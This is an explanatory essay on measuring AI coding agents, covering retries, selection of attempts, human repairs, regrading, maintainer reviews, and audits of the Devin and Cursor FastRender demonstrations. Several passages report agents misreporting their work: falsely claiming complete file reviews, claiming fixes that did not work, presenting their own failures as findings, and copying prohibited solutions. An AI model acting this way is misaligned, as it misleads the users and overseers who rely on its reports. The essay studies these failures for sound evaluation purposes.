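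Someone who plans to leave an agent alone may care more about how often every attempt succeeds. Snorkel AI (2026) reports this on its Senior SWE-Bench leaderboard as pass^3, the share of tasks a model solved on all three trials, alongside pass@1 and pass@3. In the simple picture above, an agent with a pass@1 of 51% would have a pass@3 of 69% and a pass^3 of 26%.

### Who picks the attempt

Whether a user could get the higher score depends on what picks the winner:

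| Selector | What it relies on | Can a user get this score unaided? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent or another model | Reading the code and running its own tests | Yes, if the product includes the selector |
| An automatic check | Tests already in the project, or a reference program | Yes, on jobs that come with such a check |
| The hidden grading tests | The benchmark's answers | No |
| A person | Trying out each version or reading the code | No, because somebody has to do the checking |

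Agents are poor at choosing the winning attempt without special preparation. In Cuadron and Gupta's review experiment, the best reviewer, Claude Opus 5.5, rejected 23% of the wrong implementations and 8% of the correct ones. If it had to choose between a right and a wrong attempt, and picked at random whenever it gave both the same verdict, it would pick the right one about 58% of the time. The other nine models would do so between 49% and 54% of the time. The agents' own tests don't help much either, since 59% of their undetected failures came after a clean test run. The three OpenAI models also accepted their own code much more often than other models' code, whether or not it was correct, so they would tend to favor their own attempt over another model's.

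Purpose-built selection systems can do better. In 2025, OpenHands' *SOTA on SWE-Bench Verified with Inference-Time Scaling and Critic Model* reported a rise from 60.6% with one attempt to 66.4% with five. OpenHands had trained a separate model on records of earlier runs to predict which attempts would succeed. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab describes a system that writes ten candidate patches for each issue, each with its own test. The system ranks the patches by how many of these tests they pass, and a final agent run chooses among the top three. ByteDance filters candidates with the original project's regression tests, which check that existing features still work. It says it uses no knowledge of the hidden tests, in line with SWE-bench's submission rules. A customer could run any of these systems on a private project, although ByteDance's filter needs a project that already has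 useful tests.

Verdent's *SWE-bench Verified Technical Report* states that the company's coding agent solved 76.1% of the tasks on the first attempt and 81.2% within three. The second figure counts a task as solved if any of the three attempts passes the benchmark's hidden grading tests. A customer with three patches and no hidden tests wouldn't know which one to keep, so 81.2% is the most that a perfect selector could achieve. Verdent labels both figures clearly, but someone who repeats only the 81.2% would overstate what the agent does alone.

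### How Anthropic disclosed parallel attempts

When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, it gave two scores for SWE-bench Verified and explained both in a methodology note. The first, 77.2%, is an average over 10 trials on all 500 tasks. The second, 82.0%, comes from a "high compute" setting that works in three steps:

1. The model makes several attempts at a task in parallel.
2. The system discards patches that break the tests visible in the project.
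3. An internal scoring model picks the best of the remaining patches.

Anthropic adds that this process used no hidden test information. The 82.0% is close to Verdent's 81.2%, but Anthropic's system chose one patch per task before grading, so its score is a real result for a complete system. Customers couldn't reproduce it because the scoring model was internal and the note doesn't give the number of attempts or their cost. The 77.2% score is a better guide to what a customer could expect from a single run, although the customer would have to copy that run's extra instruction to use tools "ideally more than 100 times" and to write tests first.

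Averaging 10 trials makes the 77.2% more precise without inflating it. If repeated runs vary with a standard deviation of 1 point, reporting the best of the 10 would add about 1.5 points. Picking the highest-scoring setting can inflate a result in the same way. Anthropic also got 78.2% with a larger context window, which lets the model take in more text at once, but it kept the lower score as its main result because that setup had been involved in recent technical problems.

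Digital Applied (2026) reports that Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 averages scores over five trials. In 20.9% of that model's trials on Terminal-Bench, a safety refusal made the system switch to Claude Opus 4.8 partway through. If customers get the same automatic switch, it is part of the system, but the score then reflects the work of two models.

### Retries that are easy to miss

Restarting a stalled run can be a way of selecting which attempts count, even when it looks like routine maintenance. Suppose an agent succeeds half the time, and someone watching recognizes half of the failing runs early and restarts each one once. A quarter of the runs get a second attempt and half of those succeed, so the success rate rises from 50% to 62.5%. If nobody keeps the abandoned runs, every result looks like a first attempt.

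The effect of a restart depends on which code the agent starts from. Cuadron and Gupta gave three models a fresh conversation on code that already contained an undetected mistake, without telling them about it. None did measurably better on the next request than when the old conversation continued. But restarting from the original code gives the agent a whole new attempt.

When someone rewrites the prompt after a failure, the agent gets both a new attempt and help from a person who knows what went wrong. If the new wording is general, evaluators can use it fairly by running it on every task, including those the agent had already solved. A prompt that helps the agent solve one task may cause it to fail another, and rerunning only the failures would hide that.

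Developers also retry when they tune a harness on the tasks that will produce the score. Vibe Kanban, which makes a tool for managing coding agents, noticed that its agent often ran one command at a time on SWE-bench problems when it could have run several together, so the company changed the harness to send an "efficiency tip" whenever this happened. The tip would be useful on most projects, so it isn't a hint. But if developers try ten such changes and keep the one with the best score, part of the gain is luck, just as with the best of ten identical runs. Anthropic disclosed more targeted tuning for τ²-bench, a test that includes airline and telecom customer service, by adding instructions aimed at the model's "known failure modes". In both cases, a run on new tasks would show how much of the improvement carries over.

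The same arithmetic applies to filmed demos. An agent that succeeds one time in five has an 89% chance of at least one good take in ten. A video of a flawless run is therefore very weak evidence of reliability unless the company also gives the number of takes.

### Reruns after a fault and after a bad result

Some runs fail for reasons unrelated to the agent, such as a network failure or a crash in the grading software. Repeating them is fair, but people are more likely to look for such problems after a failure than after a success. Suppose an agent solves 50 of 100 tasks, and someone blames 10 of the failures on the network and reruns them. If half of the reruns succeed, the score rises to 55%, even if the network never failed.

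Cuadron and Gupta avoided this problem by excusing no failures in the final score. Of the 2,800 first attempts, 39 never reached a gradable final state: 25 hit a grading error, 11 ran out of time or space for text, and in 3 the model stopped responding. All 39 counted as failures. Leaving them out would have raised the models' scores by 0.3 to 1.3 points. They also kept 60 requests marked as failed even though a failing test passed when they ran it again. This is slightly unfair to the agents, but nobody could use it to raise a favored agent's score.

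Other evaluators remove the tasks that cause trouble. Epoch AI notes that GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified covered 477 of the 500 tasks and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's covered 489. A score of 75% on 477 tasks could be anywhere from 71.6% to 76.2% on the full set. For Terminal-Bench, Anthropic averaged runs from different days so that server problems on one day would not decide the result.

Evaluators who do allow reruns should list the faults that justify one before they start, and have software detect those faults without looking at the score. The software then repeats every affected run with the same settings, including runs that passed, and the new result stands whatever it is. Other cases follow from this:

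| What happened | How to count it |
|---|---|
| A listed fault interrupted the run | Repeat it from the start and keep both records |
| The grading software crashed | Grade the same saved code again, with no new attempt |
| The agent used up its time or budget | Failure |
| The harness restarted the agent under a fixed rule | Same attempt, with the extra cost included |
| A person restarted a run that seemed stuck | Failure, followed by a new attempt with human help |
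| Someone reran a task because it had failed | New attempt, which can't replace the first in pass@1 |

Both kinds of rerun belong in the same log. The harness should number every start automatically, so that a gap in the numbers shows that a run is missing. Each entry should record why the previous run ended, who or what started the new one, whether that person had seen the previous result, any change to the settings, and the outcome and cost.

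### When retries are legitimate

Retries are a legitimate part of an agent's performance when the system makes them itself and chooses an answer without the hidden tests, and its developers report the cost. Repeating runs to measure a success rate more precisely is also legitimate, because evaluators count the failures too. METR, for example, does six runs per task.

Retries can be expensive. For the BOBA-Bench runs that kept each chain in one long conversation, Cuadron and Gupta estimated that an attempt with GPT-6 Astra cost $22 on average, so eight would cost about $176. An attempt with Kimi K3 cost about $10, so comparing one attempt by Astra with two by Kimi K3 would be fairer than giving each model the same number of attempts. *Claude Sonnet 4.5 High (September 2025)*, a page on Princeton's HAL leaderboard, lists costs next to scores. On CORE-Bench Hard, the model scored 44.44% for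 $92.34 in one harness and 28.89% for $87.77 in another, so higher spending is unlikely to explain much of that gap.

A user can throw away a failed attempt only if it changed nothing outside its own workspace. An agent that edits a copy of the code can try five times and submit the best version. If an agent has emailed customers or altered a live database, only its first attempt counts, so pass@1 is the relevant score.

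## Check what people repaired or regraded afterwards

After the agent has stopped and someone has picked its best attempt, people can still repair the code or change the grade. A run can also count as a success while leaving work for a person, because most graders check only part of what a project needs.

METR's *Research Update*, from August 2025, includes a typical case. An agent had to add a function to stdlib, a large JavaScript library. The function had to cut a piece out of a text without splitting an emoji. The agent's version passed the maintainers' 26 test cases, but it repeated unnecessary checks, ignored an existing function that would have done part of the job, and lacked adequate tests and documentation. A benchmark would record a success and omit the 15 minutes that the reviewer estimated a person would need to get the work ready.

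### METR's early-2025 patches

METR took 18 issues from two mature open-source projects, 15 from stdlib and 3 from Hypothesis, a testing tool for Python. Maintainers had needed 1.3 hours per issue on average. Claude 3.7 Sonnet worked on the issues alone in a basic harness, and 38% of its attempts passed the tests the maintainers had written for their own solutions. METR then reviewed one attempt by hand for each of 15 tasks. None of the 15 patches was mergeable as it stood, including the four that had passed the tests.

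| Defect | Patches that failed the tests | Patches that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 11 of 11 | 1 of 4 |
| Too few tests of its own | 10 of 11 | 4 of 4 |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 8 of 9 | 3 of 4 |
| Formatting or typing errors | 8 of 11 | 3 of 4 |
| Other problems with code quality | 7 of 11 | 2 of 4 |

Every patch had at least three of these defects. METR estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to make a patch mergeable, or 26 minutes if the patch had passed the tests. Those 26 minutes are about a third of the time the maintainers had needed to do the whole job.

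Patches that passed the tests didn't always take less work to repair. A Hypothesis patch that failed two tests needed an estimated 20 minutes of repair, while a stdlib patch whose core function worked needed an estimated 30.

These estimates are rough because nobody carried out the repairs and the reviewers had not written the original solutions. The model is also old, and both projects have stricter standards than most. The study is good evidence that tests can miss a lot of unfinished work, but it can't show how much today's agents leave.

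### What maintainers accepted in 2026

METR published a larger study in March 2026, based on SWE-bench Verified. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 patches for 95 issues. Five AI models released between mid-2024 and late 2025 had written the patches, all of which had passed the benchmark's grader. The maintainers reviewed them on GitHub much as they would any other contribution, and METR didn't tell them who or what had written each one.

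METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so a rejection didn't always mean that a patch was bad. To allow for this, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, which turns a rate of 34% into 50%. This adjustment narrowed the average gap between the models' grader scores and their acceptance rates from 35 percentage points to 24. METR concluded that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

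Some patches were rejected for style, but others were rejected because they broke something else or didn't fix the reported problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker than Anthropic's models.

METR staff also deleted stray debugging files from the agents' patches and asked maintainers to overlook missing tests. Deleting the files is a small human repair, which METR disclosed. A customer would have to delete them too, or tell the agent to.

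In another respect, the comparison favored the human patches, because human developers usually revise their work in response to reviewers, while the agents had one attempt and no feedback. METR therefore warns that its results don't show a basic limit on what agents can do, and expects that better prompts could solve many of the problems. The warning is reasonable, but a maintainer who sends feedback is helping the agent, so the result without feedback is the relevant one for someone who wants to leave an agent alone. That person could still put the project's standards in the prompt beforehand, and the standards would then be a condition of the run.

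METR also converted both sets of results into time horizons. Claude Sonnet 4.5's was about 50 minutes when judged by the grader and about 8 minutes when judged by the maintainers. The exact ratio is uncertain because the tasks cover a narrow range of lengths and METR had to extrapolate, but METR is confident that the grader greatly overstates the time horizon.

### FrontierCode and its stricter standard

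Newer benchmarks are designed to count more of this work in the grade. For FrontierCode, Lu and colleagues at Cognition had maintainers divide their criteria into blockers, which would stop a merge, and less serious points such as readability. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of all the criteria that it meets.

One task was to send every warning in a program through a new function, `LOG_WARNING()`. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning but wrote the remaining lines directly to the error output. The user sees the same text either way, and the patch would have passed ordinary tests. But if a developer later changes where `LOG_WARNING()` sends its text, the warning will be split between two places, so the maintainer made this a blocker. A person could probably fix it in a few minutes, but a score of zero doesn't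 show that the agent came close.

In the latest version, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8%. These are average scores, not shares of mergeable patches. Since no patch can score above 100%, Opus 5.5 must have cleared all the blockers in at least 45.5% of its attempts, and probably more.

The standard may be stricter than the projects' own. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged, partly because reviewers kept finding edge cases the original developers had missed. A patch that fails might therefore have been good enough for the project.

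Cognition has an interest in the results, since it sells the coding agent Devin and ranks its own model, SWE-2, against competitors' models. It has kept the tasks of the first version private, which protects them from leaking into training data but makes the grades hard to check. The new version at least doesn't favor SWE-2, which fell from third on FrontierCode 1.1 to sixth on 2.0 among the eight models that Cognition compares across versions.

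Models' output also needs repair in other kinds of work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, tested models on jobs that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, including coding, data analysis and graphic design. The two best models met 65% of the criteria for human employees, but a manager would have rejected or revised every piece of work. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the text length limit too low, so 22% of its runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a finding about the models it was testing. A person who only polished the write-up would have missed the mistake.

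The follow-up *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models tested, including the two in the title, met the standard for employees. But Epoch AI had already removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually complete it in one try, so the results understate how much of the original work models can handle.

### Fixes after the merge

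Even a merged patch may need more work. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) followed 4,505 merged pull requests from five coding agents, dating from December 2024 to mid-2025. Within 30 days, 4.5% had received a fix for a problem they had introduced. The odds of a fix were 1.62 times those for human pull requests in the same projects over the same period, with a margin of error from 1.10 to 2.39.

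The same agent opened 69.6% of the fixing pull requests, and people opened 27.4%. A person may have found the bug and told the agent to fix it, so 69.6% isn't necessarily the share that agents fixed without help. The study counted a fix only if it changed one of the same files as the original pull request, so the true rate of fixes may be higher.

Revert rates also differ between agents. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) reports that, within 90 days, projects reverted pull requests from OpenAI's Codex at about half the human rate and those from Devin at about 1.3 times the human rate. The rates for the other three agents weren't clearly different from the human rate. Evaluators who measure success by merges should therefore recheck the code after a month and find out who noticed any problems.

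### Why the agent's own report isn't enough

People would have much less to review if agents could reliably report which work they had finished. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested this with OverclaimBench, a set of five jobs that each require an agent to review a collection of files, such as a security audit of a billing service. All the files fit into the model's context window, so no agent had to skip any for lack of space. The prompt asked the agent to report how it had scoped its review.

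The researchers compared each report with the log of what the agent had opened. They counted a file as touched if the agent had seen at least one line that appeared only in that file. Even by this lenient rule, agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of the 1,140 runs. The reports were misleading in 80.4% of these incomplete runs. The agent falsely claimed a complete review in 52.8% of the incomplete runs and didn't mention the gap in another 27.5%.

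Agents' claims of a complete review were unreliable in these runs. Agents touched every file in 366 runs and falsely claimed a complete review in 409. Even if they had also claimed a complete review in all 366 complete runs, fewer than half of the claims would have been true.

The researchers had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of them, compared with 32% for agents that had touched every file. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed even more (77%), but their users knew that someone still had to check the rest.

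These rates don't apply to all coding work. Smyth and colleagues designed the jobs to require thorough reading, partly because simpler ones didn't reliably lead agents to overclaim. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) offer a better guide to ordinary work in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*. They checked 435 reports from the SWE-chat logs of real sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them.

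In one session, an agent said it had fixed database errors by creating the missing tables. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent's new code discarded every instruction to create a table because each one began with a comment. In cases like this, where a user objected and the agent admitted the problem, sorting it out took another 4.3 user messages and 12.7 minutes of agent time on average. The 12.7 minutes don't include the time people spent reading, testing and replying.

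Software can help find false reports if it has access to the log. Yang and colleagues built a detector that checks each claim against the agent's recorded actions. It scored 93% on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. The same model scored about 13 points lower when they just asked it to look for unfaithful claims. But the code can still be wrong when a claim matches the log, so someone has to check the code as well.

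### Regrading in both directions

Automatic graders make mistakes in both directions, so looking again at their verdicts is sensible. It becomes a problem when people look again at only one kind of verdict. Suppose the grader passes a share S of all runs. A careful review would strike out a share a of those passes and restore a share b of the failures. The corrected score is then

S(1 − a) + (1 − S)b

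If S is 60%, a is 20% and b is 5%, the corrected score is 48% + 2%, or 50%. Reviewing only the failures would give 62%, and reviewing only the passes would give 48%.

There is no standard value for b, so evaluators have to measure it on their own tasks. In METR's 2026 study, maintainers also looked at 31 patches that had failed the grader, and found that it had rejected valid work on one of the 27 issues they covered. Even if those issues were a random sample, the true rate could be as high as 19%, and METR didn't choose the patches at random. OpenAI's audit found overly narrow tests much more often, but it covered only tasks that its model kept failing.

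Changing a correct answer's grade from fail to pass is justified if a reviewer can point to something the test required but the task description didn't, such as the function name `get_annotation` in the Pylint task. The evaluator should then repair the test and run it on the saved code of every agent, including those that passed. Changing only the one grade would favor an agent because someone disputed its result.

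Near misses are different because the test is sound. It's better to leave the gotree copies in MirrorCode that failed a single test as failures, because counting them as successes would change the standard from "all tests" to "nearly all tests", and many other runs might then qualify too. It's also useful to report how long the repair takes, since fixing the last failing test might take anything from a one-line change to a new design.

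When an evaluator disqualifies a run for cheating, the score depends on whether that run stays in the total. Suppose 40 of 100 runs pass and 10 of those copied a published solution. If the 10 count as failures, the score is 30%. If the evaluator removes them, it is 30 out of 90, or 33%. In its 2025 study, METR removed runs in which the agent had found the maintainers' solution on GitHub, although its instructions prohibited looking at later code. METR then checked every other run on the same issues and found a few more copied solutions.

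### How to grade and repair without hiding the help

These steps keep the agent's work separate from what people do to it afterwards:

1. Freeze the output. When the run ends, save the code, the log and the agent's final message before anyone edits them. Put every later change in a separate, signed commit. If the grading software changes the code, as one of Cognition's tools can do to make different solutions testable, save both versions.
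2. Run the grader as written and record the score.
3. Grade blind. Give reviewers written criteria and a random mix of passes, failures and good human patches, without the authors or the grader's verdicts. METR hid the authors but told its maintainers that the patches had passed automated tests, which may have made them more lenient. Have two people review some of the same patches to see how often they disagree.
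4. Correct grades by rule. Write down the reason for each change and apply it to all runs.
5. Time the repair. Ask someone who knows the project to make each rejected patch mergeable, and include the time they spend reading and testing. Stop when they have spent as long as they would need to write the change from scratch, since the agent has saved no time by then.

The report can then list the results in order. Here is an invented example with 100 tasks:

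| Stage | Successes |
|---|---|
| Grader's verdict on the frozen code | 60 |
| After striking out 5 copied solutions and restoring 2 correct ones | 57 |
| Blind reviewers accept the patch with no changes | 36 |
| Blind reviewers accept it after at most 15 minutes of repair | 49 |

The agent's unassisted score is 36%. The 49% is a result for the agent and a person together, and the 13 repairs took up to 3 hours and 15 minutes in total. Reviewing may take longer than repairing. A customer who can't tell good patches from bad ones in advance has to review all 100, which would add almost 17 hours if each review takes 10 minutes.

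## Check a product demonstration against its records

A benchmark comes with a fixed task and a grader. A product demonstration usually has neither, so anyone checking it has to work out from the records what the agent had to do, what it did and who helped. The procedure has six steps:

1. Write down the exact claim. Copy the company's own words, with their date, and keep them apart from headlines and reposts.
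2. Obtain the repository and the logs. The repository should include its full history. The logs should include the agent's instructions, its commands and every message from a person. Save copies, because a company can change both.
3. Build the stated version. Use a clean machine, the company's instructions and the exact commit shown in the demonstration, since a newer commit may contain later repairs.
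4. Trace the dependencies. List the outside libraries that the program uses, including any whose code sits inside the project, and find out what each one does.
5. Date the human commits and prompts. Put them on one timeline with the start and end of each run. The name on a commit isn't enough, since an agent can save its work under its operator's account.
6. Compare the result with the task originally set. Get the wording from whoever set the task, then use the result as that person would.

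How much an outsider can check depends on what the company publishes. Cognition released a video of Devin doing a freelance job, and outsiders could compare the video only with the client's request. Cursor released the code of a web browser that its agents had written, so outsiders could also try to build the browser.

### Devin's Upwork job

When Cognition launched Devin in March 2024, Wu wrote that the company had tried giving it "real jobs on Upwork and it could do those too". In the accompanying video, according to Wu, Devin wrote and debugged code to run a computer vision model and compiled a report. The commentary *Introducing Devin* went further and suggested, with a question mark, that Devin could do real Upwork jobs 13.8% of the time, but that figure was Devin's SWE-bench score.

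In April, Carl Brown, a software engineer who runs the YouTube channel Internet of Bugs, compared the video with the client's request. 80 Level's *"First AI Software Engineer" Creators Are Accused of Lying* quotes the request. The client wanted to run the models in a particular repository, and asked for detailed instructions for running them on a rented Amazon server and an estimate for the job. Cognition gave Devin only the sentence about running the models, without the request for instructions, and told it to "figure it out".

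*Can Devin ai actually replace web developers?* (2024), a post from the hiring firm Gun.io, lists what Brown thought those instructions should cover, including the type of server to rent, how to install four-year-old software or update it, and how to move data onto the server and results off it. A report on some sample output doesn't explain any of this. The client hadn't been able to get the software versions to match, and later made a video of his own about what Devin had got wrong.

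The video also shows Devin finding and fixing errors. Brown noticed that one of them was in a file that Devin had created, which wasn't in the client's repository. An agent should be able to fix its own mistakes, but the fixes made the job look harder than it was. Brown said he could reproduce Devin's results by setting up a suitable cloud machine and running two commands.

He answered the client's actual question in about 30 minutes. *When Does 'Fake It Till You Make It' Just Become 'Faking It'?* (Palazzolo, 2024) reports that Devin took more than six hours. These are elapsed times, so they don't show how long Devin worked and how long it waited for a computer or a person. Even at that speed, an agent can save money if nobody has to watch it.

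Someone at Cognition had also typed "road damage" into Upwork's search box, which suggests that the company picked a job it expected Devin to handle. Such a choice is normal in an advertisement, as 80 Level points out, but one chosen job can't show how often Devin would succeed on Upwork.

Neither 80 Level nor Tangermann's *The "First AI Software Engineer" Is Bungling the Vast Majority of Tasks* reports a reply from Cognition. Wu's description of the video is defensible because Devin did write and debug code, but the claim that Devin could do the job is not, because the job was to write instructions. In Tangermann's account, Brown himself called the work "kind of impressive". He objected most to the company's promise that viewers would watch Devin get paid, which he called a lie.

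### Answer.AI's 20 tasks

A team at the research lab Answer.AI gave Devin 20 tasks of their own and reported the results in *Thoughts On A Month With Devin* (2025). They counted 3 successes, 14 failures and 3 inconclusive results, and published a table with a comment on each task.

With only 20 tasks, a 15% success rate is compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 38%. The tasks also weren't typical of software work in general. None of the five changes to existing projects succeeded, but at least three involved nbdev, a tool for writing software in notebooks that the team relies on and Devin never learned to use.

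Readers can use the table to apply their own standards. One success was research on building a Discord bot, where the sample code wasn't fully correct but gave the team a useful outline. Anyone who requires working code would count 2 successes. One of the inconclusive tasks was impossible because it required several applications to share a single deployment on the hosting service Railway, which doesn't support that. Devin spent more than a day trying.

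People helped with both successes and failures. Devin's first job was to copy data from the note-taking service Notion into a Google spreadsheet. The job took about an hour, including a few minutes in which a team member followed Devin's directions to set up access to Google's systems. A film of it would have been impressive and accurate. On another task, a team member worked through Devin's attempts for several hours before giving up and writing the feature themselves in about 90 minutes.

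One failure shows why testers should change something in the finished product. Devin made a color theme for a web interface. The page looked right, but when a team member tried to modify the theme, it turned out to do nothing. The colors came from the default settings.

The Upwork video and the Answer.AI trial both describe an old version of Devin. They are useful examples of how to check a claim, but they don't show what Devin can do at the end of 2026.

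### What Cursor said about its browser, and what critics found

On January 14, 2026, Cursor published a post about running large groups of agents on one project. Cursor said the agents had spent close to a week "building a web browser from scratch" and had written over a million lines of code. The code for the browser, FastRender, was public on GitHub. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, wrote on X that the browser "kind of works".

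*Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reported that the agents had run for a week without any human intervention, and its headline in Fortune said "no human help". The headline also said the agents ran a browser for a week, but the week was how long the agents ran, not the browser. In the article, the Cursor engineer Jonas Nelle said he wouldn't replace Chrome with FastRender, the agents' browser.

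Two days after Cursor's post, a programmer who writes as embedding-shapes tried to build the browser and got 34 errors. The programmer then went back through the latest 100 commits, found none that compiled cleanly, and published the list of commits tested (embedding-shapes, 2026, *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence*). Cursor's own automated checks were failing too. The company hadn't marked any version as working, so nobody could tell which one had produced the screenshots in its post.

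This is good evidence that the published code was broken at the time, but weaker evidence for embedding-shapes' suspicion that the browser had never built. The 100 commits were about 0.3% of the nearly 30,000 the project had by January 23, and because they were consecutive, one lasting error could have broken them all. A random sample from the whole history would be more informative. If none of 100 randomly chosen commits built, probably no more than about 3% of all commits would build.

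By January 19, the browser worked, and the independent researcher Simon Willison had followed newly added build instructions and used it to open Google's homepage and his own blog. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Willison, 2026) describes the pages as legible and mostly correct, with unstyled buttons and a huge plus icon floating near one button.

Willison writes that "they" had addressed the build problems within the previous 24 hours, but it is unclear who did the work. Cursor's staff may have edited the code themselves, which would be a human repair after the run, or told agents to fix it, which would be an intervention between sessions. Agents that were still running might also have repaired it without being asked. We therefore can't tell from the working version what the agents had achieved on their own by the end of their week, although the screenshots suggest that some earlier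 version could display pages.

### Wilson Lin's answers

According to *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026), an interview with the engineer behind FastRender, once a run had its instructions, people could only stop it, not steer it. The longest run lasted about a week, and at the peak about 2,000 agents worked at once.

If that is right, nobody sent corrections during the week. But Lin's account also shows that people shaped the project between runs and before them:

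- He started FastRender as a personal project in November, and it later became a three-week research project at Cursor.
- His team developed the browser and the harness together, using progress on the browser to see how well the harness worked.
- They split the browser into several streams of work, each with its own instructions and machine.
- They gave the agents the official web specifications, and taught them to compare screenshots with a reference image.

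Any changes people made to the harness in response to earlier runs were interventions, as were the tools Carlini added for the C compiler. Some of the browser's code dates from the project's early days, so the week-long run probably didn't start with an empty folder. The longest run may have gone "a week without human intervention" even if people intervened at other points in the browser's development.

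Lin recalled that one of the busiest periods produced thousands of commits per hour. Even 1,000 an hour for a week would make 168,000, far more than the project's total. The rate may have been a brief peak, or the public history may leave out some commits. Logs with the start and end of every run would resolve the discrepancy.

The agents chose almost all of the outside libraries themselves. Some are common in software of this kind, such as Skia, which draws graphics, and HarfBuzz, which arranges letters into text. Taffy is harder to reconcile with "from scratch", because it calculates where things go on a web page for two of the main layout methods. An agent added QuickJS, an existing JavaScript engine, because the agents writing FastRender's own engine hadn't finished, and planned to replace it later.

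Lin conceded that the agents should perhaps have written some of these parts, and said he had never specified how much they had to build themselves. Willison concluded from the display glitches that FastRender wasn't just a wrapper around an existing browser engine. The list of dependencies is better evidence for this, since a badly connected engine could also cause glitches. "From scratch" is still too strong, but the libraries aren't hidden human help in the run, because they were written for general use, the agents selected them, and anyone could see them in the repository.

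Lin also explained the build errors. If every commit had to compile, agents would often have to wait for each other, so the team let them introduce small errors. Other agents fixed these after a few commits, and the number of errors stayed roughly stable.

Suppose 1 commit in 20 breaks the build and each break lasts 5 commits. An average of 0.25 breaks would be present at any time, and if they occur independently, about 78% of commits would still build. If each break lasts 100 commits instead, an average of 5 would be present and fewer than 1% of commits would build. The 100 failures in the stretch that embedding-shapes tested therefore mean that errors there were more frequent or lasted longer than "a few commits" suggests. They may still have lasted only a short time. If all 30,000 commits came from a single week, 100 of them would cover only about half an hour.

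Tolerating errors during the run is a reasonable way to gain speed, but it doesn't explain why Cursor published the code without first finding a version that worked. The agents could have spent the last hours of the run only fixing the build, and the company could then have marked the working commit as the result.

When Lin demonstrated the browser on January 22, it loaded GitHub, Wikipedia and CNN slowly but usably. An agent had disabled JavaScript while others worked on the engine, so many interactive sites wouldn't have worked. Lin said Cursor had never intended FastRender as a usable product, and that a newer experiment was removing Taffy. In July, *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (Lin, 2026) still described the project as a browser built from scratch. By then Lin was comparing old and new groups of agents on rebuilding SQLite, a database program.

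### One person and one agent

According to *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* (Willison, 2026), the critic, embedding-shapes, was so annoyed by the excitement over FastRender that they spent three days directing a single Codex agent to build another browser. It had 20,000 lines of code and used no outside Rust libraries, although it relied on the operating system to display images and text.

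Willison tested a browser with about 20,000 lines of code by opening his blog in it. The layout, color gradients and a small icon were right, but one image was missing. FastRender had about 1.6 million lines by his count, or 80 times as many.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of human steering, because FastRender's agents were attempting much more, including a JavaScript engine, and embedding-shapes had already looked through FastRender's code. A fair test would give the same Codex agent three days alone with the same initial instructions. It would also record how many hours the person spent directing the agent, which over three days could be anything from a few hours to most of their waking time.

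Two projects with very different amounts of human direction produced similar screenshots of the same blog, so a screenshot is poor evidence of autonomy. The smaller project's name, one-agent-one-browser, doesn't mention the human, but the title of Willison's post lists the human first. His readers therefore know that a similar result would take an engineer as well as an agent.

### Which charges concern hidden human help

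The complaints about both demonstrations mix human help with poor results and exaggerated wording. They separate as follows:

| Charge | What it concerns | What the records show |
|---|---|---|
| Cognition shortened the client's request | Hidden human help | Devin got an easier task than the client had set |
| Cognition chose a suitable job | Hidden human help | The search term suggests it, but not how many jobs the company considered |
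| Devin fixed its own bugs and took hours | Quality and presentation | Brown's analysis supports both points |
| Devin got paid | Wording | The video doesn't show it; a contract and payment record would |
| People steered Devin during the job | Hidden human help | Unsettled without the full log |
| FastRender's code didn't compile | Quality | True of the 100 commits tested |
| FastRender wasn't "from scratch" | Wording | True of some important parts |
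| FastRender had "no human help" | Hidden human help | Lin denies steering during runs but describes human work between them |
| People repaired FastRender's build | Hidden human help | Unsettled |

The strongest finding of hidden help in Cognition's demonstration is that the company changed the task. For Cursor, it is the difference between one unattended run and a project that people had been shaping for weeks. Lin described that work openly in the interview, but someone who read only the Fortune headline wouldn't know about it. His statement that nobody could steer a run is plausible because it describes how the harness worked, which other engineers could check. But it remains the company's own account until someone outside the company sees the logs.

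Settling the dispute over the repair would take fairly little work. An outsider could build every commit from January 16 to 19 and find the changes that made the browser work, and Cursor could then look those changes up in its agents' logs. Building every commit would be safer than repeatedly halving the range of commits, which is the usual way to search for such a change. Halving works only if the build stays broken until one fix and keeps working afterwards, and FastRender's errors came and went.

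## Correcting a time horizon for human help

METR's time horizon combines about a thousand runs into one figure, which people use to compare agents and forecast progress. Human help can inflate this figure. But because METR publishes its formula, anyone who knows how much the help raised the success rate can estimate what the horizon would have been without it.

### How METR measures a time horizon

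1. METR prepares software tasks, each with written instructions and a program that scores the result. The version of the suite that it released in January 2026 has 228 tasks.
2. Skilled contractors attempt each task against the clock. METR combines the times of the successful attempts using the geometric mean, which turns times of one hour and four hours into two hours. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report that 29% of the tasks had no usable timings, so METR relied on an expert's value for those.
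3. The agent makes six independent attempts at each task. It works alone until it finishes or reaches a limit on time or on tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes.
4. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's success rate from the logarithm of the human time. With a logarithm, going from one hour to two counts the same as going from ten to twenty.
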